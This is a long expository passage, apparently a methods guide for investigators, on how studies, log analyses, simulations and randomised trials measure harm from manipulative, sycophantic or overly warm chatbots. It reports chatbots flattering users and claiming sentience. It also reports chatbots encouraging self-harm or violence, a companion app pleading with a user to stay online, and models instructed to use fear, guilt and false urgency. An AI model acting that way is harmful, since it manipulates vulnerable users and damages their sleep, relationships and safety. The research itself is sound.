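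Moore and colleagues studied far fewer people in much more depth. Their 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The classifier found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and claims or hints of sentience in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may become romantic.

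When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives conflicting figures, 33.3% and 17%, for how often the chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence when users expressed violent thoughts. An investigator should check the data before relying on either figure.

These chats are strong evidence of what happened in some severe cases, but not of how common such cases are. The researchers also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so there is no comparison group. Long conversations that ended harmlessly might contain just as much flattery. Ifländer and colleagues describe the study as covering more than 391,000 conversations, but that figure counts messages, so their description makes the sample look about 80 times as large as it is.

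### What company data cannot show outsiders

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the instructions they gave their classifiers, so outsiders can run the same tests on donated chats. But outsiders cannot check the published rates, because they do not have the companies' conversations. They also have to rely on each company's choice of users, dates and definitions, and cannot tell whether it ran other analyses that it did not publish.

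Even full access to a company's logs would leave some questions open, because the logs omit the user's life outside the chat and any use of a rival's chatbot. Phang and colleagues note that they would have liked to adjust for basic facts about users, such as gender, but ChatGPT did not have this information. Old conversations may also have been deleted. Sharma and colleagues used rated conversations for their historical analysis because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time.

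Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported an injury. The borderline cases would be the most useful for building the missing comparison group. To assess a particular claimant's case, an investigator needs that person's full log and the model's settings at the time, which published averages cannot replace.

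### Whether more manipulation has more effect

A count of manipulative messages measures exposure, and the best evidence against using it to measure harm comes from experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They ran nine studies, including the finance task described earlier, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and also covered public policy and food supplements. In each study, participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either read one-sided cards or exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy.

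One version of the chatbot had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. The other also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

In the policy conversations, a language model checked replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, attacks on another group and false urgency. It detected at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% from the chatbot given only a goal. The instructions more than tripled the share of replies with a detected cue but did not consistently increase the manipulation's effect.

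| Topic | Goal-only chatbot compared with the cards | Further effect of instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people hardened or switched their view, or took the petition step | None detected |
| Investment | More people hardened or switched their view, or staked a bonus | More people hardened their view; no other effect detected |
| Food supplements | Fewer people hardened their view | More people switched sides |

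The results also varied by cue. People changed their views and behaviour less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and changed their views more often when the chatbot attacked another group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have used guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective. The researchers did not adjust these results for the number of cues they tested.

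Participants in India also differed from those in the UK and US on most measures. Some of the difference between topics may come from the study's design, because the supplement cards, written as focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear how much the instructions changed the chatbot's behaviour on the other two topics.

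Each participant had just one conversation, so the experiments don't show whether cues that have little effect in one evening add up over months. They also don't show that manipulation is harmless, since the chatbot given only a goal still changed many people's minds. For the companion app, an investigator could not tell from a count of 250 pleas how many hours of sleep the user lost because of them, or whether 125 pleas would have caused half the loss.

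### Simulated users

Researchers cannot ethically expose lonely people to months of manipulation, but they can simulate it. They write a persona, such as one based on the woman with the companion app, and have one language model play her while another scores the conversation. To imitate months of use, they split the conversation into dated sessions, carry over whatever the real app would remember, and add events such as a new job. They can then run the same persona hundreds of times with the pleas and hundreds of times without them, which is impossible with a real person.

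The 2026 simulations suggest that both sides of a conversation can go wrong gradually. In tests by Weilnhammer and colleagues, concerning behaviour increased within ten turns. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Nicholls and colleagues in which the build-up of earlier conversation alone made models give delusional replies. A chatbot that passes a test in its first message may therefore fail it after a long exchange.

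Other simulations replace the persona with a mathematical model of a reasoner. Moore and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Chandra and colleagues, which found that sycophantic chatbots can cause delusional spirals even in an ideal Bayesian, someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In a simplified example, a user gives a far-fetched idea a 1% chance of being true and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each agreement then doubles the odds the user gives the idea. If the chatbot always agrees and the user treats each agreement as new evidence, ten agreements raise the user's confidence from 1% to 91%. The user calculates correctly from a wrong assumption about the chatbot. Results like this show that a spiral doesn't require irrational thinking, but they don't measure how often real people fall into one.

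Long simulations tend to drift. Mitchell and colleagues note that most current simulators cover only a few sessions and that the scenarios become less realistic over time. The persona may forget that she wanted to see her friends, or agree with everything because the model playing her was trained to be agreeable. Either could lower her resistance, which would then look like an effect of the app. Running the persona with a neutral chatbot for the same number of sessions helps reveal drift, since any change that also appears there is not due to the app's pleas.

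Simulations can also reproduce stereotypes. A model that plays a 75-year-old may make her confused by technology in every run, so adding more runs would only repeat the stereotype. Simulations also cannot reliably reveal kinds of harm absent from the model's training data. Building personas from consenting users' real chats should help with the stereotypes, but researchers would still need to compare the results with real conversations.

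Akbulut and colleagues found that, in their policy task, chatbots used manipulative cues more often with simulated people than with real ones, probably because the simulated people behaved differently in conversation. Simulation is therefore more useful for comparing versions of an app, or for finding failures to look for in real logs, than for estimating how often real users encounter those failures.

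### Protecting privacy during long-term monitoring

A record of cumulative exposure has to link one person's conversations over months, which makes it far more sensitive than a single chat. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool that uses models to read conversations and gives researchers only rates and summaries of groups of similar chats. This protects users well, but privacy restrictions also led the study to analyse each conversation alone. Phang and colleagues linked conversations through an internal user number. They kept the classifiers' labels but not the text, and the only other user information they connected to the number was survey answers.

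Mitchell and colleagues recommend stronger protections, including federated logging, which can keep conversations on the user's own device and send out only summaries, and local differential privacy, which adds random noise before anything leaves the device. In a simple version of the second method, the device secretly flips a coin. On heads it reports truthfully whether the behaviour occurred, and on tails it reports yes or no at random. No single report proves anything, but researchers can still estimate the rate:

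true rate = 2 × (share of yes reports − 0.25)

If 30% of devices report yes, the true rate is about 10%. But for behaviour that affects 1 user in 1,000, there is so much noise that about 3 million users would have to report before the standard error fell to half the true rate.

Repeated reports also weaken the protection. If the behaviour occurs every week and the device flips a new coin each time, it will report yes about 39 times in a year, compared with 13 times if the behaviour never occurs. Anyone who sees all 52 reports can easily tell the two cases apart. A monitoring scheme therefore needs a limit on the total number of reports per person, as well as noise in each report.

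Consent given in January may not cover what a user confides in September. Mitchell and colleagues favour dynamic consent, which lets people revise their permission during a study. The woman's chats also describe her husband and friends, who never agreed to take part, so researchers should remove their details where possible. Moore and colleagues removed identifying information before their analysis and do not plan to release the full logs.

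Monitoring becomes riskier when people act on its flags. Moore and colleagues suggest exploring whether crisis responders could review flagged chats and step in directly. With the classifier in the worked example, more than 98% of those reviews would expose a private conversation that had been flagged by mistake. Automatically checking more of each flagged conversation before a person reads it could reduce the number of mistaken reviews, but would also miss some people in danger.

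Deleting the text as soon as the classifier has labelled it protects users but prevents anyone from checking whether a flag was false. A reasonable compromise is to keep the weekly counts for the whole study and, with the user's permission, to keep an encrypted random sample of the messages until an independent reviewer has checked the labels.

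## Running randomised trials that last for weeks

A labelled log can show that a companion app pleaded with a user 250 times, but not how she would have slept without the pleas. The most direct way to find out is to choose at random which users get them. If an investigator tosses a coin for each of 1,000 users, the two groups will start with similar numbers of lonely people, bad sleepers and people going through a divorce, and they will also be similar in ways that nobody thought to measure. Randomisation also rules out reverse causation, because a person's loneliness cannot affect the coin toss.

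Randomisation makes only the assigned groups comparable. How long people chat, whether they drop out and whether they come to see the chatbot as a friend are all determined after assignment, and adjusting for them can make the groups differ in other ways. Suppose an analyst compares only people who chat for three hours a night. Those who chat that long without any pleas to stay were probably lonelier to begin with than those whom the pleas kept online, so the comparison would mix the effect of the pleas with that of earlier loneliness. The main analysis should therefore compare everyone by the group they were assigned to, whatever they went on to do, which is called intention-to-treat analysis.

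### Design choices for slow effects

Ideally the versions of a chatbot differ in only one behaviour, but this is hard to arrange. Users can talk a chatbot out of its assigned style. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked for a change of style halfway through, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while a model steered through its internal activity shifted by less than a quarter of a point. But steering also raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy, from 37% to 89% over a steering range somewhat wider than the one in the main trial. The effects of the warmer versions may therefore be partly due to flattery.

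A neutral version can also take work to build. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, found that leaving out instructions to agree was not enough, because language models tend to agree anyway. After the model wrote a reply, they used a second pass to remove any remaining affirming language.

The main control group should get the same chatbot without the pleas. A second control group with no chatbot can reveal harm that every version causes. Giving that group something else to do for the same number of minutes helps separate the chatbot's effect from that of a paid daily task on a screen. Researchers can also take a chatbot away from people who already use it, which is often the only acceptable way to study heavy use.

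Researchers should run a trial for longer than the harm takes to appear, and survey participants again some weeks after it ends. If isolation follows chatbot use by four months, as Folk and Dunn's survey suggests it might, six months is a sensible minimum. Researchers need to fix the length in advance, because checking the data every week and stopping at the first significant result produces many false positives.

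Repeated surveys let researchers model each person's path instead of comparing two averages at the end. A common model is

score = a + b × group + c × week + d × group × week + uᵢ + vᵢ × week + error

where "group" is 1 for people who get the pleas and 0 for everyone else. The gap between the groups is b at the start and grows by d each week, so d is the estimate of an effect that builds up. The terms uᵢ and vᵢ give person i their own starting level and their own slope. Without them, the model would treat twenty answers from one person as if they came from twenty people, and the results would look more certain than they are.

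In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points out of 100 more engaging than colder ones after the first conversation. Ratings then fell by 0.17 points per session for the warmer versions and rose by 0.19 for the colder ones, so the gap shrank to about 4 points over the next 19 sessions. A one-day test would have greatly overstated how much people like a warm chatbot in the long run.

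Fitting a straight line to the weekly scores can also make a late jump look like a steady rise. In the same trial, people's sadness that the week's conversations were over rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. Most of that rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot for good. Researchers should plot the weekly averages before describing any change as a steady build-up.

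### Protecting the people in the trial

A trial that exposes people to something because it might harm them needs a strong justification and close monitoring. Kirk and colleagues put a button for reporting harm in every conversation, gave participants educational material each week, and explained the research to them at the end. Participants used the button only to report technical faults.

A small pilot can reveal problems before a larger trial exposes many people to them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) first tested their relationship-advice chatbot on 119 people for two days. They saw it escalate the emotional content of some conversations, so they rewrote its instructions before the main trial. Afterwards they told all participants, including those who had left early, which version of the chatbot each had used, and offered to delete the participants' data.

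Researchers running a trial that lasts months should also set stopping rules. For example, if a participant's score on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire rises by six points, a clinician could call them and the researchers could pause their use. Someone independent of the research team should compare the groups during the trial and have the power to end it. These precautions make the trial less realistic, since a company's customers get no weekly education and no clinician, so it will tend to understate the harm that happens outside it.

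### Nine versions of ChatGPT

The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT combined three ways of talking to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). The nine conditions averaged 109 people each. Neither the way of talking nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

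Combining two factors in this way is efficient because the researchers can compare everyone who typed with everyone who had the neutral voice, whatever they talked about. Each comparison has roughly 330 people per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations (SD) but not one much smaller. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not have detected a harm common to all nine conditions.

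People who chose to chat for longer ended the month worse off on all four outcomes, but their amount of use was not randomised. Future trials could get closer to showing whether use causes harm by offering a randomly chosen half of heavy users a free tool that limits their chat time. Suppose the people offered the tool average half an hour less chat a day than the rest and end up 0.06 SD less lonely. If the offer affects loneliness only by cutting chat time, each daily hour of chat adds about 0.12 SD of loneliness, at least for the kind of user who responds to such an offer.

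Despite the null result, the trial did find a change in whether people would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that the same 981 people's preferences moved from humans towards AI over the month, but only when the conversations turned personal. They found a similar shift in shorter experiments. After talking for five minutes about an emotional experience, 70% of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human stranger.

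A stated preference for confiding in ChatGPT is a plausible early step towards withdrawal, but it is not itself a harm, and someone who has it may still call their sister. Four weeks may be long enough to change that preference but too short to change someone's social life.

### A dose-response curve for warmth

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 British adults to each of five levels of chatbot warmth, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (no steering) to +1 (effusive). Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

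A dose-response curve plots the average outcome at each level of exposure. In studies of toxic substances, investigators often look for a line that climbs with the dose. To allow for other shapes, Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve to the dose, λ:

outcome = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

For engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship, b₁ was positive and the later terms were negative, so the curves rose and then bent down. Of the five levels, +0.5 was where the curves were highest. Because the levels were half a unit apart, the true peak could be somewhat above or below +0.5.

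The location of the peak matters because commercial chatbots appear to be close to it. The researchers used another model to score 100 chatbots on the same scale of warmth. The median chatbot released in 2025 matched a dose of 0.28, and scores had been rising by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The scoring used one reply to each test prompt, so it may not reflect how those chatbots behave after weeks with the same person.

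People's liking for the warmer versions faded while their attachment grew. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations was 6 points higher out of 100 with warmer versions than with colder ones, and it also rose slightly faster. People felt more understood by the warmer versions at first, but this feeling declined over the month. Addiction research distinguishes liking from wanting, and in some addictions people want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues see early signs of this pattern here. The evidence is thin in one respect, because the difference in how fast sadness rose only just reached significance (p = 0.045) and the final week strongly influenced the trend.

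### Saying goodbye

People may give polite or embarrassed answers when asked whether they feel attached to a chatbot, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either finish at once or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot. Pay was fixed, so staying took time and earned nothing extra. The 44% who stayed had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left at once (66 points against 36).

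Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions but also fairly common with the coldest one, so the warmer versions, averaged together, did not differ significantly from the colder ones. People may have said goodbye to the coldest version for a different reason, such as curiosity, and 16% of them felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other warmth levels.

Many people say "thank you" to a chatbot after one question, so 44% is hard to interpret without a comparison. Kirk and colleagues compared it with a separate study of 1,506 people who had a single session. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session. The odds ratio of 2.02 implies that about 28% said goodbye after one session, so goodbyes were about 1.6 times as common after a month, not twice as common.

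Participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. Both studies recruited from the same pool of British adults, but people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may like chatbots more than people who sign up for a single conversation. The comparison between the studies is consistent with attachment growing through repetition, but it is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each study.

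### One extra case in 23

To look for individuals in trouble, the researchers estimated two slopes for each person, one for liking the chatbot and one for sadness when the week's conversations ended. They classed people whose liking fell while their sadness rose as showing a pattern of dependency. The number needed to harm is the number of people who must be exposed for one more to develop a problem:

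number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The published odds ratio implies that about 25.4% of people with warmer versions of the chatbot showed the pattern, compared with 21.0% of people with colder ones, a difference of 4.4 percentage points or one extra person in 23. The difference was one extra person in 11 between people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot and people who talked about policy with a cold one. The second comparison is closer to how people use a companion app.

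The one-in-23 figure is imprecise. The researchers used a one-sided test, which tests only for an increase, and got p = 0.025. An ordinary two-sided 95% interval would range from roughly one extra case in 12 people to no extra cases. The evidence for the one-in-11 result is stronger (p = 0.002).

"Harm" is also too strong a word for what the figure counts. The classification used only the direction of each slope, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counted the same as someone in distress. The sadness slope was based on four weekly answers to one question. The statistical model also pulls each person's slope towards the average, which was upward, so some people whose sadness barely changed will have been classified as rising. An investigator can cite the figure as evidence that warmth shifts people towards a worrying pattern, but not as a rate of addiction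 or injury.

Four weeks of warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, but the topic of conversation had a small effect on emotional health. People who talked about their emotional lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about policy (0.06 SD, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.11). This could mean that daily talk about feelings did harm or that debating policy did good. Compared with people who had one session, those who talked about their emotional lives were no worse and those who talked about policy were 0.09 SD better, which suggests that debating policy did good. But this is again the non-randomised comparison, and the interval printed for the 0.09 (0.08 to 0.25) is so lopsided that one of the figures is probably a misprint.

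### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They chose from topics in which the user was doing or considering something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so a chatbot's agreement could do harm.

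Three of the four main outcomes did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above others. The fourth was whether participants would rather take a personal problem to the AI or to friends and family. Participants still leaned towards friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and then held, so the effect does not seem to have kept growing.

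Satisfaction with real social contact was lower in the sycophantic group (5.51 out of 7) than in the neutral group (5.70). The difference is 0.20 SD, so a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were the same. Time spent with other people did not differ. The researchers had named satisfaction in advance, but only as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

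Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. They found that the drop in satisfaction was associated with a smaller gap between feeling understood by the AI and feeling understood by people. The trial randomised the chatbots but not how understood people felt, so this explanation is less certain than the drop itself. If it is right, people could see their friends just as often but get less from them, which a diary of social hours would not show.

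### Comparisons with no chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ in loneliness or social health. But with the 155 people who finished, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is over twice the drop in satisfaction that sycophancy produced.

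After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported more need for company or someone to talk to than the word-game group, but the difference had gone by day 21. This could reflect a healthy desire for other people's company or a need that Replika heightened and did not meet. The follow-up four weeks later was more reassuring about companion apps, as only 22% of the Replika group had kept using the app after the trial, while 62% of the other group had kept playing the word games. But the games were popular newspaper puzzles, which makes this a demanding comparison, and 6 of the 65 people in the Replika group who responded were still using the app.

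Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people used a chatbot for social and emotional conversations every day and 60 carried on as normal. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more.

The strongest evidence that ordinary AI use affects social life comes from having people stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. The second group gave up AI for a day, rather than not at all, so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study.

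Compared with that group, people who abstained for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 SD (p = 0.03) and saw more people in person. The gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. Emotional state, general well-being and working time did not change significantly. Some abstainers wrote that they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result is little evidence about manipulation. It suggests that an AI can displace human contact simply by being useful, and investigators should consider this before blaming a manipulative feature for a user's isolation. The effect did not depend on how many minutes a day people had used AI, but people who had held an account for longer benefited more from the break. This could be because they had built up a habit over months, or because early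 adopters differ in other ways, since account age was not randomised.

A change caused by AI can also be hard to classify as good or bad. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which students, and later a national sample, reflected on their careers for four days with a chatbot or in a plain journal. The chatbot users became less committed to their career plans, which may have harmed those whose plans suited them and helped those with bad plans.

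### Evidence of benefit

Trials have also found that chatbots help people. According to *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), experiments have shown that talking with an AI companion can temporarily reduce loneliness, particularly when people feel heard. Structured mental health programmes delivered by AI have reduced anxiety and improved well-being, especially among people who were lonelier or had less support. The people who seem most exposed to harm may therefore also benefit most.

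These findings are consistent with the null results from longer trials, because a conversation can improve someone's mood without improving their health a month later. A few hours of relief has some value, but it doesn't show how people will fare over the following year.

An app can also benefit its users by preventing a decline. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial with US college students of Flourish, an app in which an AI coach leads users into short well-being exercises. The researchers wanted to know whether the app raises well-being or keeps it from falling. If students' well-being drops as exams approach, an app that keeps its users level has helped them, but only comparison with a group without the app can show this. The same comparison is needed to detect harm when an app's users stay level while people without it improve.

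### Are the effects small, or are the trials too weak?

These results may mean that chatbots do little lasting damage. Trials by separate teams, with different chatbots and different control groups, found no detectable change in general well-being. The largest was precise enough to make it unlikely that warmth changed emotional health by more than 0.05 SD on average. Vulnerable people did not fare noticeably worse either. Guingrich and Graziano found no greater social impact among the 31 Replika users with more signs of psychological vulnerability than among the other 47, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with weaker social networks were no more affected on the main outcomes.

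The other reading is that the trials could not have detected the kind of harm that worries people. The best argument for this is how little contact participants had with the AI.

| Who | Assigned contact | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues (personalisation trial) | 15 to 20 minutes a day for 5 days | 1.3 to 1.7 hours |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for 4 weeks | 1.7 to 3.3 hours |
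| Fang and colleagues | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | At least 2.3 hours |
| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 10 minutes a day for 21 days | At least 3.5 hours |
| The woman with the companion app | 2.5 hours a night for 4 weeks | 70 hours |

The woman in the running example exceeds every trial's minimum exposure on her second evening. A null result at a twentieth of her exposure is weak evidence about her, just as a trial of one cigarette a day would be weak evidence about a heavy smoker.

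Short fixed sessions also prevent one of the main ways AI manipulation causes harm. A chatbot's pleas to stay online do damage when people stay and lose sleep or time with friends. If every session ends after ten minutes, the pleas can't keep anyone online longer. And when researchers pay everyone to come back, they can't tell who would have come back compulsively.

The samples leave out many of the people most at risk. Most participants were paid volunteers from online panels who could keep to a daily schedule. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who depends on it might well refuse. Even a representative sample would contain few rare cases. If a warm chatbot caused a severe crisis in one user in 1,000, there would be a 45% chance that a trial giving it to 800 people would include no crises. If no crises occurred in a trial of that size,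 the true rate could be as high as about one in 270.

### Flaws that can create an effect or hide one

Dropout is a bigger problem for measuring the lasting effect of abstaining from AI than for measuring the immediate effect. Two weeks after the trial, Zhao and colleagues found that the abstainers were 0.16 SD less lonely than the one-day group, but 76% of the abstainers answered that survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. The effect would disappear if, compared with the one-day group's respondents, the missing abstainers were about 0.2 SD lonelier and the missing members of the one-day group were about 0.2 SD less lonely. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the gap in response rates makes it possible.

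Ibrahim and colleagues reported no significant difference in dropout between conditions, but the published statistic is consistent with a test of the three chatbot groups alone. About 16% of people with a chatbot failed to finish, compared with 10% of those without one, though people with a chatbot had to complete 12 conversations and the others only two surveys. Comparisons between the three chatbots are therefore safer than comparisons with no chatbot.

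People who know that researchers are watching may behave better, or report that they do. After the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the abstainers reported using AI much less than the other group reported, but the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. Some abstainers may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, or switched to an assistant that the records did not cover. Researchers can easily keep participants from knowing which style of chatbot they have, but not whether they have one. Guingrich and Graziano reduced the feeling of being watched by waiting until the end to ask for people's chats, but they lost the chats of anyone who refused.

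Measuring many outcomes makes a chance finding more likely. A common remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of a study's reported findings that are false. With five outcomes, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.01, the next with 0.02 and so on up to 0.05, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. Kirk and colleagues applied it within groups of related outcomes. Zhao and colleagues did not apply it to their main loneliness result, because they had named loneliness in advance as a separate hypothesis. That is legitimate, but the loneliness result (p = 0.03) would not remain significant after much correction.

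A trial can also fail to separate the effects of exposure from those of time. Akbulut and colleagues gave 992 people daily relationship advice for five days from a chatbot with no personal information, one with memories of earlier sessions, or one with a profile from a survey. They concluded that repeated exposure, more than personalisation, drove the changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed. But all three groups had the same number of sessions, so exposure was not randomised. Practice with the questionnaire could have produced some of the change. Adding a group that answered the daily surveys without talking to a chatbot would have separated the effects of exposure from those of time and practice.

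Another limit is that the trials used old models. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, and Ibrahim and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, both well behind the chatbots people use in late 2026. Newer chatbots could be more absorbing, or safer, as most were in the simulated conversations described earlier. If the dose is measured as behaviour, researchers can score a new chatbot on the same scale of warmth and see where it falls on the curve, but the curve won't show the effects of abilities the old model lacked. For an investigation of past harm, an older model may be the right one to test, since the person may have used it.

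The first reading has better support for ordinary adults who chat for a few minutes a day, at least over a month. That evidence does not cover people who spend hours a night with a companion app, because none of these trials assigned participants that much contact.

The most useful next trial would recruit such people and switch off the pleas for a randomly chosen half of them. A company could run it with consenting adult users, change nothing else, let both groups use the app as much as they liked, and track their sleep, social hours and spending for a year. No participant would get a worse app than before. If sleep and social hours recovered only in the half without pleas, the pleas were causing the damage. If neither half changed, and the trial was large enough to detect a change that matters, the investigator would have to look for another cause.

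## Estimating effects from everyday use

Until a company runs such a trial, most evidence about months or years of heavy use will come from people who chose it. That evidence may partly reflect who chooses to use chatbots heavily, as may the link between heavy use and worse outcomes in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same people for a long time, or by studying an event that changed their use for reasons unrelated to how they felt.

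### Following the same people for a year

Folk and Dunn's twelve-month survey, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, is the best example so far of a study that follows people over time. Chatbot use predicted later emotional isolation but not a significant loss of social connection. Low social connection also predicted more chatbot use.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 adults in the UK, US, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys, but only 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so some of these people may never have treated a chatbot as a friend.

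The survey partly tests the Association for Psychological Science's explanation that social connection is too stable to shift easily. People who went through a breakup tended to report less social connection four months later, so the measure can detect the effect of a serious loss. If chatbot use reduces social connection, its effect is probably smaller or slower than a breakup's. Breakups and other major life events did not predict more chatbot use, so they are less likely to have caused both the use and the isolation.

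Two-way panel models estimate both directions at once:

loneliness next time = a × loneliness now + b × use now + error

use next time = c × use now + d × loneliness now + error

The number b shows whether use predicts later loneliness, and d whether loneliness predicts later use. The terms with a and c account for the tendency of lonely people to stay lonely and heavy users to stay heavy users.

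With raw scores, these equations mix comparisons between people with comparisons of the same person over time. Suppose Ana chats for ten hours a week and rates her loneliness at 7 out of 10, while Ben chats for two hours and rates his at 3. Comparing them suggests that people who chat more are lonelier. But if Ana's loneliness stays at 7 whether she has recently chatted for eight hours a week or twelve, her own record gives no evidence that use affects her loneliness. She may be a lonelier person who likes chatbots.

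A random-intercept model separates the two comparisons by giving each person their own average and analysing only departures from it. Researchers can then test whether Ana is lonelier than usual after using the chatbot more than usual. This removes confounding by stable facts about her, such as her upbringing, but not by things that change, such as losing a job.

Comparing people with themselves can also remove the harm from the estimate. If three years of heavy use before the first survey made Ana lonelier throughout the study, that harm is part of her average, which the model removes. A null result is therefore weak evidence against harm that built up before the first survey.

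A survey taken only once can't show how people changed over time. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness, while neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were related to it. This does not rule out harm, because some users may have been lonelier before they started and others less lonely. Adjusting for problematic use or a small social network could also hide harm if heavy use had caused either.

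### When loneliness is both a cause and a result

Lonely people use chatbots more and are more likely to become depressed, which is a reason to adjust for loneliness. But if earlier chatbot use made them lonely, the adjustment removes part of the harm the investigator wants to measure.

Suppose researchers follow 2,000 people for a year. In the first six months, half of them use a companion app heavily because their phone company happened to give them a free subscription, and the rest use it lightly. By midyear, 60% of the heavy users and 20% of the light users are lonely. After that, everyone chooses how much to use the app, and 75% of lonely people use it heavily, compared with 25% of the others.

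The table covers the 1,200 people whose use stayed heavy or stayed light all year.

| Use all year | Lonely at midyear | People | Chance of their choice in the second half | Weight | People after weighting | Depressed at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Yes | 450 | 75% | 1.33 | 600 | 40% |
| Heavy | No | 100 | 25% | 4 | 400 | 20% |
| Light | Yes | 50 | 25% | 4 | 200 | 30% |
| Light | No | 600 | 75% | 1.33 | 800 | 10% |

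With no adjustment, 36.4% of the heavy users and 11.5% of the light users are depressed, a gap of about 25 percentage points. This overstates the app's effect, because lonely people were more likely to keep using the app heavily and less likely to keep using it lightly. Comparing heavy and light users separately among lonely people and among everyone else gives a gap of 10 points. That gap is too small, because it leaves out the depression that the app caused by making people lonely.

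Inverse-probability weighting counts each person by 1 divided by the chance that someone with their history would have made the choice they made. The 100 heavy users who were not lonely each count as four people, because they also represent the 300 others who had the same first six months but then cut back. After weighting, 60% of the heavy group are lonely, as at midyear, and 32% are depressed, compared with 14% of the light group. The 18-point gap is the right answer for this example because it includes the harm that passed through loneliness but not the effect of lonely people choosing the app.

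Ordinary adjustment for loneliness can also make heavy use look protective. Suppose some people are lonely because of a bereavement that nobody recorded. Among lonely people, those who had used the app lightly are more likely to be bereaved, because the app is less likely to have caused their loneliness. Bereavement also makes people more depressed, so heavy users may look better off by comparison. Weighting avoids this error provided that bereavement affects later use only through the loneliness that the researchers measured.

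In a longer study, the researchers calculate a chance for every period and multiply them:

weight = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

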